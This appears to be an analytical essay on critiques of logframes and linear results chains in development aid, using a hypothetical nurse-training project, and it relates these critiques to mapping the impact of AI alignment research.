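# Critiques of logframes and linear results chains in development aid, and what they imply for mapping alignment research impact

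## Logframes, results chains and theories of change

The logical framework, or logframe, is a table that summarises a development project on a page or two. Governments and charities pay for these projects in poorer countries, and examples include roads, schools, vaccination campaigns and advice to a ministry. The table sets out what a project will spend and do, what it will deliver, what should change in people's lives as a result, and what lasting benefit should follow. Consultants drew up the first one for the United States Agency for International Development (USAID) around 1970. *The logical framework* (2015), a guide from INTRAC, a British organisation that trains and advises charities, describes it as both the best-known and the most hotly debated planning tool in development. Arguments about research on the safety of artificial intelligence now use the same kind of chain from spending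 to lasting benefit, so aid agencies' half-century of experience with it is relevant there too.

### The matrix

The original logframe has four rows. The bottom row lists the inputs, which are the money, staff and activities that go into the project. The second row lists the outputs, which the project itself delivers, such as trained teachers or a finished clinic. The third row states the outcome, a change in other people's behaviour or conditions that the outputs should bring about. The top row states the impact, the wider and lasting benefit the project exists to achieve. Older logframes call the outcome the "purpose" and the impact the "goal". Many agencies now separate activities from inputs, so the sequence becomes inputs, activities, outputs, outcome, impact. Aid workers call this sequence a results chain because each step should cause the next.

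Each row has four columns. The first gives the objective in plain words. The second gives an indicator, an observable sign of whether the project has met the objective, usually with a target and a date. The third, "means of verification", gives the source of the data. The fourth lists assumptions, the conditions outside the project's control that must hold for one step to lead to the next.

A hypothetical project shows how to fill in the table. A district health programme spends $2 million to train 400 nurses. With more nurses at work, the share of births attended by a trained nurse should rise from 40% to 60%, and maternal deaths should fall by a quarter.

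| | Objective | Indicator and target | Means of verification | Assumptions for the step to the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Impact** | Fewer women die in childbirth | Maternal deaths per year fall by 25% by year 4 | District death register | None |
| **Outcome** | More women give birth with a trained nurse present | Share of attended births rises from 40% to 60% by year 4 | Household surveys in years 1 and 4 | (1) Clinics have drugs and blood in stock; (2) women with complications reach a hospital that can operate; (3) no epidemic or conflict pushes deaths up |
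| **Output** | The district has more trained nurses | 400 nurses pass the licensing exam by the end of year 2 | Exam records | (1) The health ministry hires the nurses and they stay in the district; (2) women can reach a clinic and afford it; (3) families want a nurse at the birth |
| **Inputs** | Run the training courses | $2 million spent | Programme accounts | (1) Enough qualified candidates apply and finish; (2) hospitals release trainers and teaching wards; (3) prices stay near the budget |

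The first and last columns make up the vertical logic, which is the project's causal argument. According to the European Commission's *Checklist for assessing the quality of the Logframe Matrix* (2025), if the result at one level is achieved and the assumptions at that level hold, then the result at the next level will follow. If 400 nurses qualify, the ministry hires them, women can get to the clinics, and their families want them to go, then attended births will reach 60%. Practical Concepts Incorporated created the matrix, and its manual, *The Logical Framework* (1979), requires the planned results and assumptions at each level to be sufficient together for the level above.

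That standard is demanding, and some arithmetic on the invented project shows how much a row can leave unstated. Suppose the district has 20,000 births and 80 maternal deaths a year. The plan moves 4,000 births a year from unattended to attended and expects 20 fewer deaths. If nothing else changes, these figures are consistent only if 6 women die in every 1,000 unattended births and 1 in every 1,000 attended ones. The planners have therefore assumed that a nurse makes a birth six times safer. That may or may not be true of the district, but the figure isn't in the matrix, and someone has to calculate it to see that the plan depends on it.

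Such questions belong in the assumptions column, and the manual calls for managers to work at it. Its running example is a rice project that needs rain from May to October. If weather records show that June and July were too dry in eight of the last twenty years, the assumption of adequate rain fails, and the planners can build irrigation, find another project that will build it, lower the harvest target, or drop the scheme and free the money for something else. Once work begins, the manager should keep checking the assumptions, and should use them afterwards to explain why the project did or did not succeed.

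The horizontal logic runs across each row, from the objective to its indicator and the data behind it. Practical Concepts Incorporated wanted every indicator to specify a quantity, a quality and a time. It also required that evidence for one level not be reused as evidence for the next, a rule that planners often broke. In its example, a new health centre with medicines in stock and doctors on the payroll does not prove that anyone has received care. Planners would have to count children immunised or babies safely delivered. By the same rule, 400 exam passes are not evidence of who attended a birth.

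The firm also drew a line across the matrix between the outputs and the outcome. Below the line, a competent manager should be able to turn the money into trained nurses, and must account for any failure to do so. Above the line, too much depends on other people, so the manager only has to do what a reasonable person would do to bring about the outcome, and warn superiors early if it is not going to happen.

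### Origins at USAID

The problems that the logframe was meant to fix help explain why it separates outputs from outcome. In 1969 USAID commissioned a study of how it evaluated its projects. The consultants found that plans were vague and had many objectives with no clear relation to the activities, so nobody could say what a successful project would look like. Managers had to justify their projects by the ultimate benefits, but they did not want to be responsible for those benefits because so much was outside their control. As a result, they took responsibility for no results at all. Evaluators had no agreed targets, so they relied on their own ideas of good and bad, and their reports started arguments more often than they improved projects.

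Gasper (2000), in the critical review *Logical Frameworks*, credits the four-by-four logframe matrix to Leon Rosenberg and other consultants, who worked on it in 1969–70 at Fry Associates and then at Practical Concepts Incorporated. The matrix seems to have been an aid document from the beginning. By their own account, its designers drew on military and aerospace experience from the Polaris submarine and early satellite launches, but they developed the matrix for USAID and the problems they had found there. A popular version of the history, which INTRAC repeats, instead has the logframe start as a military planning tool and pass to NASA before reaching USAID.

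USAID tested the logframe in 1970 and introduced it in 30 country programmes that year and the next. MacArthur (1993) reports in *The Logical Framework*, a University of Bradford literature review, that from 1971 staff had to include the matrix in every technical assistance proposal they submitted for final approval, and that from 1974 the agency applied it to all its foreign aid projects. According to MacArthur, the matrix was meant to give evaluators something to compare results with years later, but officials soon found that having to write down objectives improved their plans, and planning became its main use.

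### ZOPP and the spread to other donors

The first logframe was a set of boxes with little advice on how to decide what to put in them. Around 1980 the German technical cooperation agency, GTZ, hired Practical Concepts Incorporated to help it develop a procedure for this. The result was ZOPP, from the German for "objectives-oriented project planning", which GTZ introduced in 1983 and made compulsory in 1986.

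ZOPP has twelve steps, and the matrix first appears at the sixth. The planners begin by listing the people and institutions with a stake in the project. They then agree on one core problem and draw a problem tree, with causes below the problem and effects above it. For the invented district, the core problem might be that most women give birth without a trained nurse. The causes might include a shortage of nurses, distant clinics, fees and distrust, and the effects might include untreated bleeding and deaths. Next, the planners turn the problem tree into a tree of objectives by rewriting every negative statement as a positive one ("clinics are distant" becomes "clinics are within reach"). They compare the branches, choose one that the project can act on, and copy it into the first column of the matrix.

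The branches that planners leave out of the project can still affect it, so they reappear in the fourth column as assumptions. If the district chooses to train nurses, for example, distance, fees and distrust can still keep women from giving birth with a nurse present. ZOPP planners call an outside condition a "killer factor" when it is necessary for the project but very unlikely to be met, and they should then redesign the project or abandon it.

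GTZ did all this in workshops that brought the parties together under an outside moderator, who posted comments where everyone could see them. The method allowed for up to five workshops over the life of a project. The hope was that people who had argued over the problem together would feel committed to the plan.

Other donors had begun to copy the Americans well before ZOPP. Canada's aid agency tested the logframe in 1974 and decided a year later to use it worldwide. Britain's aid agency adopted it in the mid-1980s, and by the early 1990s Norway, Denmark and the European Community had versions of ZOPP. Two donors held out longer, for reasons similar to later criticisms. Sweden's agency used the hierarchy of objectives but not the numerical targets, because it preferred exploratory projects that built up institutions. It adopted the logframe in 1993. The World Bank accepted the underlying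 logic but thought the form could become an intellectual straitjacket. It adopted the logframe in the mid-1990s. Gasper found that by 2000 nearly all aid funders used logframes and usually required the organisations they funded to use them.

Much of that regime is still in force. The European Commission's 2025 checklist sets the minimum for a logframe in 22 questions. A logframe must have at least one output, one outcome and one impact, each with an indicator, and every indicator needs a baseline, a target and a data source. The Commission's guide for grant holders lists the logframe among the annexes that form an integral part of the contract. Enabel, Belgium's development agency, supplies a blank matrix to complete in its *Logical Framework for the Action* (2024). British rules are broader. Under the *Programme Operating Framework* (2025) of the FCDO, the UK's foreign and development ministry,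 every programme needs an approved business case, and staff measure its outputs and outcomes in a "results framework". The logframe is the most common type of results framework, according to INTRAC's *Programmatic results frameworks* (2024), and donors often require one as a condition of funding. USAID is no longer among the donors, since the US government shut down its operations in 2025.

### The case for the tool

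Logframes had serious defenders, although people who have to fill them in complain about them a great deal. Basil Cracknell and J. E. Rednall made the fullest case for the tool in 1986, when they advised the British aid ministry on whether to adopt it. Gasper reports their argument in three parts.

One benefit of the logframe was that it gave an overview of a project. Previously, a project's objectives were scattered across large documents. Writers now had to gather them on a single page, along with the outside conditions and the data that monitoring would need, so a busy senior official or someone new to the project could quickly grasp the whole. Gasper quotes an example from the British ministry of the kind of flaw such a page could expose: a project whose objective was to send three fisheries experts to a country to promote fishery development. That objective runs together the input (three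 experts), the activity (whatever they do there), the output and the purpose. An official who has to put each in its own row will notice that nobody has said what the experts are supposed to achieve.

Cracknell and Rednall also argued that the logframe was workable in an ordinary bureaucracy. They thought that good principles of analysis have little lasting effect unless an agency builds them into compulsory routines with clear instructions. Cost-benefit analysis had become established partly for that reason. The logframe, with its fixed boxes, could make thinking about objectives routine in the same way.

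Their remaining argument was that even an imperfect matrix was better than none. They granted that outputs and objectives are hard to define and measure in some projects, and harder at the upper levels, but argued that there was so much room for improvement that the matrix would surely help. This claim is modest, and I think critics have the most trouble answering it, because they have to show that a poor logframe leaves a project worse off than the vague plans USAID's consultants found in 1969.

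The evidence for the logframe came mostly from officials. Gasper calls the 1986 study exceptional for the range of agencies it consulted in Europe and North America, but typical in consulting no aid recipients. Cracknell and Rednall thought the logframe worth having only if trained people used it thoughtfully and from the start of a project's design. Cracknell went further in 1989, arguing that an agency would do better to discard the matrix if staff filled it in at the end to complete the paperwork.

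### Theories of change and alignment research

A theory of change is an account of how and why an intervention should lead to change. The term covers both the document and the practice of questioning it. Evaluators came to the idea differently from planners. According to University of Wisconsin Extension's *Background Information on Logic Models*, they had to measure the impact of programmes and kept finding that the goals were vague, or that nobody was running the programme in a way that could produce the results. For the nurse project, a theory of change would have to explain why a woman who would otherwise give birth at home should go to a clinic, who in her family decides, and what reason there is to think more nurses would change that decision. A theory of change can have branches and loops, whereas a logframe has a single column. In practice the two overlap. USAID had project teams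 write a theory of change to go with a logframe or some other model, INTRAC describes how to draw the theory first and then copy its steps into the rows of a matrix, and the European Union's template, *Logical framework and Activity matrix* (2021), treats the links between the rows as the theory of change.

Alignment research is technical work that aims to make AI systems pursue the ends their developers and users intend. A researcher might look for a way to detect that a model is giving false answers on purpose, or to train a model to accept correction. People who fund this work or are choosing it as a career want to know how it will affect safety. That is difficult to observe because a harm that never happens leaves no record and, unless the researcher works for the company that builds the system, somebody else decides how to build it. So they map the steps in between, in which research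 produces a published method, a developer adopts it by using it to train, test or release a real system, and the system becomes safer as a result. In the terms of the logframe, the published method is the output, adoption is the outcome and safer systems are the impact. Like the 400 nurses, the paper is the part of the chain that the team can promise to deliver and a funder can count, while adoption and impact depend largely on other people.

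## How a short causal chain misdescribes a project

Critics of the logframe object that a single column of four rows distorts most of the causes a real project depends on. Few of them object to making planners state how each result should lead to the next. Gasper made the argument in the most detail, taking the faults one at a time because some have easy fixes and others have none.

### Too few rows

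USAID staff called squeezing too many causal steps into too few levels "jamming". The nurse project's logframe goes from 400 exam passes to a 60% attendance rate in one step. In between, the ministry has to create posts, the nurses have to take them, and the clinics have to stay open at night. Families have to hear that a nurse is there, and someone has to decide that the woman should go while there is still time to travel. The planners put some of these steps in the assumptions column, which is meant for conditions outside the project's control. But the project could do something about several of them, such as opening hours, if they had their own row.

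Jamming was worst at the top of the matrix, where planners had only two rows to connect a modest project to a national or humanitarian aim. For example, USAID funded a manpower planning project in Jamaica whose goal was to reduce unemployment and underemployment, and national statistics were the indicator. Gasper objects that many stronger forces affect those rates. He would have tracked the employment of the people the project dealt with and compared it with that of similar people outside the project.

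Planners can add rows to the matrix, since four was only a minimum. MacArthur reports that USAID's 1980 training volume offered eight variations, including extra rows for intermediate outputs and subsector goals, although early users mostly kept to the standard form. In 1997 GTZ separated what a project provides, how people use it, how they benefit, and the wider goal for the sector. In the nurse project these would be nurses on duty, women coming to the clinics, fewer deaths, and a healthier district. For complex programmes, INTRAC's *Beyond logframes* (2015) suggests expanding the matrix or using several.

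Bakewell and Garbutt (2005) thought that extra rows made a programme easier to map but complicated a method that many people already found bewildering. Their review of how charities used the tool, *The use and abuse of the logical framework approach*, drew on interviews and on questionnaire replies from 18 organisations. One charity's regional office had built a framework that ran from field activities up to international headquarters, and the links did not work.

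Early manuals also tended to allow only one outcome and one impact per project, with good reason. MacArthur explains that supporters of a vague plan could claim it served several objectives, some of which conflicted. With a single outcome, managers know what to protect when money runs short.

Many projects try both to deliver something quickly and to reform an institution slowly. Suppose the district also wants its nursing school to keep going after the money ends. Foreign tutors might be the surest way to get 400 passes by the end of year 2, but they would leave the school no stronger. Under the one-outcome rule, the school either drops out of the matrix or appears only as a means to attended births, so the matrix gives a manager no reason to choose the slower work of strengthening it. Objectives about how a project works, such as giving villagers a say in it, are even harder to place because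 they are not end states that come after the outputs.

Donors can relax this rule and still use the matrix, as the European Commission's checklist does. But a second outcome still requires an explanation of how it competes with the first, and the matrix has no column for that.

### Loops, delays and loaded words

According to Gasper, nearly every problem tree is a web, because causes cut across branches and effects feed back into their causes. The project's 400 nurses could easily start such a feedback loop, which could raise or lower attendance. Women who are treated well at a clinic may tell their neighbours, and attendance then rises without further spending. Or 4,000 extra women may arrive at clinics that are too small for them, and the crowding may drive later mothers away.

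In *Beyond Logframe* (2010), a collection from FASID, a Japanese foundation that trains development workers, the Austrian consultant Richard Hummelbrunner points out that a logframe matrix can list several items at each level but cannot meaningfully show how they interact. The matrix also shows causes running only upwards, so it leaves out feedback and delays.

Every indicator in the matrix should have a date, but the date sets when a result is due and doesn't show how long the cause takes to work. If the survey in year 4 finds that nurses attend 48% of births, planners can't tell from the matrix whether the plan has failed or is merely late. Gasper adds that planners with no clear order of events in mind tend to write the upper rows as more general descriptions of the lower ones.

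Rick Davies, a British evaluation consultant whose work Hummelbrunner describes, makes a more ambitious change by filling the logframe's rows with actors instead of stages. For the nurse project, the rows might be the programme, the ministry, the nurses, the families and the pregnant women, and influence could pass in both directions between actors in neighbouring rows. This is an improvement, partly because each row now names someone who has to act. However, the rows still record only the main path through a network, and the other relationships end up among the assumptions.

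The wording of objectives can also remove the causal claim. Gasper's example is a set of objectives that Sweden's aid agency issued in 1998 to illustrate good evaluation practice. They contained words like "better", "improved" and "effective" where the neutral word would have been "changed". If the nurse project's output were "improved maternity care" and its outcome "better-served mothers", the outcome would follow from the output by definition, because care that served mothers no better would not count as improved. An evaluator who confirmed that step would learn nothing about the district. If the output were instead "400 nurses pass the licensing exam", the step could be tested, because the nurses could pass and the women could still stay at home.

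Clearer writing can fix this fault if somebody is free to insist on it. Gasper thought the fault was serious where one party has much more authority than the other. A funder may call a change an improvement because it worked in the funder's own country, and a recipient who needs the money is unlikely to ask whether it would be an improvement where the project runs.

### The last column

Planners should deal with most of these difficulties in the assumptions column, but it is often the weakest part of the matrix. INTRAC's guidance in the 1990s told planners to fill it in second, after the objectives, but Gasper reports that most users worked from left to right and reached it last, tired from a long argument about indicators. Some wrote "proper implementation", while others repeated the project's own hypothesis that the inputs would lead to the outputs, or left the boxes empty. The University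 of Warwick's *Logical Framework (Logframe)*, a guide for researchers, cites a 2012 review by Isabel Vogel that found the column tended to contain blanket disclaimers.

Tiredness is only part of the reason people neglect the assumptions column. One of Bakewell and Garbutt's respondents called it the most important part of the matrix and said that people filled it in for the sake of completeness. Bakewell and Garbutt suggest that a candid list of risks may make a project look risky to its donor, and that thinking hard about the assumptions could undermine the project's logic and lose the grant. Their sample was small and drawn largely from existing contacts, so it can't establish how common this was, but the incentive is clear. Gasper noticed it too. Officials are in a hurry to move money at the design stage, and by the time of a review they have a stake in the project.

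What counts as an assumption also depends on who fills in the form. MacArthur notes that Canada's 1980 guide listed only Canada's own resources as inputs and put the host country's contributions among the assumptions. In the nurse project, the funder has to assume that the ministry will be willing to hire. The ministry, which has to find the salaries, makes that decision itself, but it has to assume that the funder will pay for the whole course.

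Several agencies changed the logframe's layout. Norway's merged the two middle columns so that users would reach the assumptions column sooner. GTZ added indicators for the key assumptions so that someone would have to monitor them. Gasper also proposes moving the assumptions to the left of the objectives, or dividing them into conditions the project can influence and conditions it can't. A practitioner writing on a blog run by Oxfam would replace the label "assumptions", since people list assumptions and then forget them. The practitioner prefers a column of statements beginning with "because", which would have to explain why the plan has a good chance of working.

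These changes are easy and sensible, but Gasper doubts that layout is the main cause. He thinks it helps more to give a motivated group the job of checking assumptions and the access it needs to do so. Social planners at the British aid ministry used the assumptions column this way in the 1990s. It gave them an official way to ask how people would respond to a project. Engineers and economists had previously been able to brush such questions aside.

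### Sufficient links and necessary links

Officially, a link in the matrix means that the lower result is *sufficient* for the higher one, given the assumptions. People often take it to mean that the lower result is also *necessary*, so that attended births can reach 60% only if the 400 nurses pass. Sometimes they treat the assumptions as necessary too, even when a condition would only help.

Gasper thinks these further claims are often wrong, and the nurse project illustrates why. Attendance could reach 60% with 300 new nurses if the district abolished clinic fees, or with no new nurses if those already in the district moved from quiet hospitals to busy clinics. Deaths could fall without any change in attendance if ambulances became faster. The matrix is a claim only that one route will work, and it leaves open whether there are others.

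An evaluator who mistakenly believes that the lower result is necessary for the higher one will see that only 300 nurses qualified and conclude that there is no point in checking whether attendance changed. Gasper cites Gilroy Coleman's 1993 article on water and sanitation projects against this inference. A planner with the same belief adds too many components to the project, because every helpful influence looks like something the project must secure.

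More generally, a matrix records only one of many possible sets of figures. An economist would want to know how attendance changes with the number of nurses, fees and distance, and could then ask whether the last $500,000 would do more good if spent on bus fares. The matrix gives only 400 nurses and 60%, which is enough for a summary, but a reader cannot work out the alternatives from it.

### Nine assumptions at 90%

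The nurse matrix lists nine assumptions, three in each of the lower rows. Suppose that each has a 90% chance of holding, and that whether one holds has no bearing on the others. The chance that all nine hold is

0.9 × 0.9 × … × 0.9 (nine times) = 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39, or 39%.

A planner who checks each assumption on the list will find it fairly safe, yet the plan will probably fail because at least one of them won't hold. For the whole plan to have a 90% chance of success, each assumption would need a nearly 99% chance of holding. Gasper thinks people habitually underestimate this effect. He quotes a 1987 review for USAID by R. R. Solem, who found that designs that seemed to have dealt with every link fell short in the vast majority of cases, because only one link had to fail.

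The 39% is the chance that every condition in the plan is met. If the links are sufficient, the chance that deaths fall by a quarter is at least 39%, because deaths might also fall in some other way. It is exactly 39% only if every assumption is also necessary. Treating the links as necessary when they are not makes a project look more fragile than it is, while failing to multiply the probabilities makes it look safer than it is.

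Now suppose that a charity is working on a second route. It finds women with dangerous pregnancies and moves them close to a hospital before labour begins. This would be enough on its own to cut deaths by a quarter, and it has nine assumptions of its own with the same odds. The target is missed only if both routes fail:

1 − (1 − 0.39)² ≈ 0.62, or 62%.

A single chain cannot show this gain, because a logframe joins the items in a row with "and" and has no way to write "or". If the planners added the charity's work to the matrix as another output, with its nine assumptions beside the original nine, a reader would multiply all eighteen, get 15%, and conclude that the second route had made the project much less likely to succeed.

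In practice the assumptions would not be independent. A budget crisis at the ministry might stop the hiring, empty the drug stores and close the teaching wards together. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a crisis in which all nine assumptions fail, and that otherwise each holds about 95% of the time, so that each still has a 90% chance overall. The chance that all nine hold rises to 58%, because when failures happen together, there are more cases in which nothing fails. If all nine always held or failed together, it would be 90%. Correlation can also lower the chance that all nine hold. If the ministry paid the new nurses out of the drug budget, meeting one assumption would make another less likely to hold, and the overall chance could drop below 39%.

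Correlation between the two routes lowers the chance that at least one succeeds. Both may need drugs and blood in the clinics, a hospital that can operate, and a year without epidemic or war. If the routes share those three assumptions and the other six on each side are independent, the combined chance is 57% instead of 62%. If they shared all nine, the second route would add nothing. A planner deciding whether to pay for a second route would therefore want to know which assumptions it shares with the first. The matrix doesn't show this because it includes only one route.

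The arithmetic still understates the format's problem, because it treats each assumption as either true or false. A nurse half an hour from an operating theatre will probably prevent more deaths than a nurse five hours away, but the assumption "women reach a hospital" doesn't stop holding at any particular distance. Gasper distinguishes outside factors whose effect an evaluator can subtract from the project's, factors without which the project has no effect, and factors that raise or lower the effect by degrees. The logframe can accommodate the first two kinds, but he counts the third among its insuperable limits.

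### What the frame leaves out

Gasper named three ways logframes go wrong, and Hummelbrunner's chapter for FASID repeats them. A "logic-less frame" is a matrix that somebody invents after designing the project, usually because a donor requires one. The boxes make the plan look logical, though nobody reasoned it out in that form. A British aid official wrote in 1994 that the logframe had become a desk exercise, which staff completed at the last minute to secure funding. A "lack-frame" is a matrix so simple that it omits vital aspects of the project. A "lock-frame" is a matrix that nobody updates.

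Even careful people can produce a lack-frame. Any summary of a project leaves things out, which is why it is useful. The omissions do damage later, when officials who have seen only the summary make decisions. Bakewell and Garbutt observed that whatever is missing from the summary tends to be forgotten.

Effects that nobody planned are among the things most often missing. "Tunnel vision" is the habit of looking only for progress towards the stated objectives, which Gasper (1999) calls "intended effects by intended routes" in *Evaluating the "Logical Framework Approach"*. The nurse matrix includes the assumption that hospitals will release trainers and teaching wards, but it has no place for what happens to the patients on those wards while the trainers are away. It also wouldn't show a fall in vaccinations if the new midwifery posts drew nurses out of the vaccination service. The first of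 these effects is quite predictable, so calling it "unintended" is misleading. Gasper likewise points out that the format has no room for bad results that everybody expects.

Good results can also go unreported when they fall outside the plan. Bakewell and Garbutt cite a 2005 case study by Ken Harley of an education project whose most striking success was very difficult to report for this reason. Hummelbrunner saw the problem more widely in the 1990s, when he worked on projects under PHARE, the European Union's aid programme for Central and Eastern Europe. The countries were changing very fast, and managers working to fixed plans overlooked important developments or played them down as "undesired" effects. This is one person's account, and he blames the programme's slow and rigid administration as much as the matrix. Still, in both cases people could see what was happening but had no place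 in the matrix to record it.

Some manuals now include questions about negative effects in their checklists. Evaluators then notice these effects, but according to Hummelbrunner they usually consider them separately from the project's causal argument. Rewarding people based on the indicators would narrow their attention further.

### Faults of use and faults of format

Defenders of the logframe usually reply that the tool is sound but people use it badly, which Bakewell and Garbutt called a common chorus. The defenders are right about some of the problems listed. A new layout can deal with jamming, the limit of one outcome, and the position of the assumptions. Training can teach planners to avoid words like "improved", to start the matrix before the project is designed, and to stop treating a sufficient link as a necessary one.

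Training can't fix other faults, because a column of objectives can't show a feedback loop, an alternative route, an influence that varies by degrees or a side effect. A skilled planner knows when to draw or write something else. Gasper sorted the faults similarly. He thought jamming could be remedied, but that the problems of process objectives and neglected alternatives could be fully resolved only by going beyond the format.

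Even the fixable faults may persist. Gasper (2000), in *Evaluating the 'logical framework approach' towards learning-oriented development evaluation*, asks what to make of a tool whose defenders regularly have to say that its users must be intelligent and careful. In his longer review, he applies the logframe to itself. Introducing the matrix is a project, and one of its assumptions is that the agency's staff will have the time, skill and support from above to think hard about causes. Where this assumption is very unlikely to hold, it is a killer factor, and ZOPP's rule for killer factors applies to the matrix too.

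The matrix format's faults do little harm where the causal link is short and well established. Gasper takes an example from Paul Garner's 1997 piece on health aid in *The Lancet*. Trials have shown that giving women iodine reduces cretinism and child deaths in areas where deficiency is common. A programme in one more district can count the women it reaches and reasonably infer the health benefits, so a four-row matrix describes it well. The nurse project is harder to describe this way, because a nurse's effect depends on the hospital that supports her and on the families who decide whether to call her. For a project like that, Gasper would still allow the matrix as a quick sketch, but not as a design that a contract binds everyone to carry out.

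## The lock-frame, or how a plan becomes fixed

A project that begins with a sound plan can fail because nobody changes the plan. A logframe becomes a lock-frame when staff fill in the matrix, the funder approves it, and everyone then treats the figures as settled, whatever happens during the project. Gasper describes this as freezing the matrix for "one-way accountability", in which the recipient answers to the funder but not the reverse.

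A lock-frame is a plan that later information can't change. It may have been the best plan anyone could have written at the time. That makes it different from a plan that is already wrong when the parties sign it, such as one to train more nurses for a district that has plenty of nurses but whose clinics close at night.

A plan is also different from a commitment. Some promises are useful only if people keep them when it becomes inconvenient. If a ministry creates 400 posts because a funder has promised four years of money, the funder shouldn't pull out in year 2 because the project has become unpopular at home. A promise to publish the number of maternal deaths is of little use if it lapses when the number rises. But a plan to train 400 nurses assumes that training nurses is a good way to get births attended, and it should change if that assumption turns out to be wrong.

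The logframe puts plans and commitments in the same table, which makes revision awkward. A funder asked to cut the target from 400 nurses to 240 can't easily tell whether the manager has learned something or fallen behind. Some resistance is reasonable, because if managers could lower every target they were about to miss, evaluators would have nothing agreed to measure against, like USAID's evaluators in 1969. The funder needs to know whether an assumption has failed, and whether the manager can show it.

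### When the nurses emigrate

Suppose that by the middle of year 2 the nurse project has trained 240 of its 400 nurses, and half of those 240 have taken jobs abroad. The matrix assumed that the ministry would hire the nurses and that they would stay in the district. That assumption has failed, but the output indicator doesn't show it, because it counts every nurse who passes the exam, including those who then leave the country.

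The original plan expected 400 nurses to attend 4,000 more births a year, or ten each. At $5,000 a nurse, the project has spent $1.2 million of its $2 million on the first 240. If the manager carries on and half of the remaining 160 leave too, 200 nurses will be working in the district at the end. At ten births each, they will raise attendance from 40% to 50%.

The manager's other idea is to train auxiliary midwives from local villages for the same $5,000. Foreign hospitals don't recognise the auxiliary certificate. If the midwives all stayed and each attended as many births as a nurse would, the district would have 280 trained staff, including the 120 remaining nurses, and attendance would rise to 54%.

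| | Nurses who pass the exam (target 400) | Trained staff in the district | Attended births (target 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| Switch to auxiliaries | 240 | 280 | 54% |

Switching means that 800 more women a year give birth with a trained attendant, but the project misses its output target by 40%. The output is the part of the plan the manager has to answer for. If she carries on, she can report that the project delivered everything it promised and that emigration, which was outside its control, caused the shortfall in attendance. If she switches, she has to explain why the project fell 160 nurses short of its target.

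The designers of the logframe foresaw this kind of problem. The Practical Concepts Incorporated manual of 1979 told managers to word assumptions so precisely that they would notice a failure coming. One example starts with the assumption "equipment available on time". The planners ask what could delay the equipment, think of a dock strike, and reword the assumption to say that the government and the dock workers' union will sign a labour contract by a particular date. If the signing looks doubtful, the manager can replan. The nurse project could have used the assumption "no more than one new nurse in ten leaves the district within a year".

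The manual also tried to protect managers from blame. By approving the matrix, a manager's superiors accepted its assumptions and shared the judgement that the project would probably work. If an assumption failed, the manager could say so without fear of taking the criticism alone. But the manual conceded that managers find it hard to report that a project isn't having the expected effect, because doing so might end the project. Reporting this is harder still when the superior is a funder in another country, who can give the next grant to someone else.

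### How the boxes lock

A plan starts to become fixed before the project begins. INTRAC lists fundraising and accountability among the logframe's many uses, and a project often has to use the same table for both. Staff competing for a grant have reason to write firm figures and leave out their doubts. In Devex's *Logframes errrgh*, a post on a news site for aid workers, a practitioner who likes the thinking behind logframes describes helping several programmes complete one-year logframes in a donor's uniform format, an exercise that was ultimately about filling in boxes to get the money. Gasper reports a harsher case, which a Jamaican recalled at a conference in 1997. A donor had herded people into a hall to fill in a ready-made matrix as a condition of funding, and they did so in quiet rage.

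People who fill in a matrix for these reasons don't expect to use it, so they have little incentive to keep it up to date. But the funder may take it seriously. *Fiddling while Rome Burns* (2015), a paper from the Springfield Centre, a development consultancy, says donors use the logframe to make sure that the organisations they pay do certain things. The logframe sets targets in advance, and payment often depends on meeting them. An estimate made to complete a proposal can therefore become a term of the contract.

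Other documents then come to depend on the logframe. Martinez and Cooper (2019), in *Assembling performance measurement through engagement*, examined project proposals and monitoring reports from aid organisations in Guatemala and El Salvador. Funders had connected the logframe to budgets, operational plans and strategic plans, with numbered cells to show users where to copy a total from one form into another. The study is about how people come to work with such systems and doesn't measure how often they revise a plan, but it suggests why revision is laborious. A manager who replaces nurses with auxiliaries may also have to change the budget, the work plan and every form that draws on them.

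Gasper points out that the parties to a project often agree more easily on precise inputs, activities and outputs than on precise aims. Yet a project should often leave those levels flexible so that it can learn. When trust is low, a funder tends to enforce them most strictly, because impact is hard to show. The nurse project could easily end up with a strict obligation to produce 400 exam passes and a much weaker one to reduce deaths.

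By the time the nurses start leaving, the manager has several reasons to say nothing. GTZ's staff said they seldom rethought a plan, partly because they were afraid of seeming to admit a mistake, felt tied to their partners, and didn't want to ask their superiors for new approval or face another appraisal mission. The manager would face these problems immediately, while a better plan would benefit women who give birth a year or two later.

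A locked matrix doesn't always lock the work. Bakewell and Garbutt found that many organisations put the logframe aside once a project began and returned to it only when headquarters or the donor asked to see it. Bornstein's research in South Africa described project managers who used the donor's favourite phrases to win the money and later wrote the reports in the office. Some charities in poorer countries kept one set of goals for themselves and others for their funders. The nurse project might train auxiliaries and describe them to the funder as nurses. This would be better for the women than keeping to the plan, but the funder would never learn that nurses emigrate, and might pay for the same plan in the next district.

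### The record at USAID and GTZ

MacArthur cites an internal USAID review from 1984 that covered 263 project evaluations. In many cases, the original assumptions had stopped being relevant after a few years and nobody had changed them. He gives no figure for "many", so we can't tell from his account how common the problem was.

Other USAID reviews found similar problems. Hageboeck and others reported in the early 1980s that staff filled the cells with relevant-sounding information that didn't fit together, and didn't keep their promises to collect and use data. Solem interviewed the agency's evaluation officers for the 1987 review and reported that people often treated logframes as fixed blueprints. Solem thought the agency had to keep reviewing its assumptions and adjusting its plans, and added: "Logical? Yes. Common practice? No!" USAID had used the logframe for longer than anyone else,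 so inexperience doesn't convincingly explain these problems.

Britain's aid ministry had a similar experience. The official who complained in 1994 about last-minute form-filling also said that the ministry had introduced the system "by edict" and had not realised its benefits. The ministry then began a major effort to improve how staff used it.

The German case is more telling, because GTZ had designed ZOPP to replace solitary form-filling with careful group analysis. Many people at GTZ said it often made objectives clearer and more coherent, and made the agency more open about how it chose them. But accounts from inside GTZ in the 1990s also said that planners frequently skipped the stakeholder analysis or ignored its results. The workshops became rituals that rarely involved a broad range of people, and for a long time only headquarters staff attended the crucial first one. The resulting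 matrices were oversimplified, yet staff treated them as beyond question. Local organisations typically stopped using the method when the foreign money and advisers left.

In 1996 and 1997 GTZ gave up much of this. It relaunched ZOPP as one set of tools among many, told staff to use it flexibly and selectively, and stopped prescribing its procedures. It also considered a minimum plan containing only the strategic goals and a ceiling on inputs, with the partners working out the rest as they went along. Kievelitz, a contributor to the debate, wanted the parties to agree on "target corridors" instead of exact targets. The nurse project might then aim for between 50% and 65% of births attended. The change is good evidence that GTZ thought its compulsory system had become too rigid, but not that the looser system worked better. In 2000 Gasper thought it was too early to know, since judging each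 of the earlier versions had taken a dozen years or more.

### What charities told Sida

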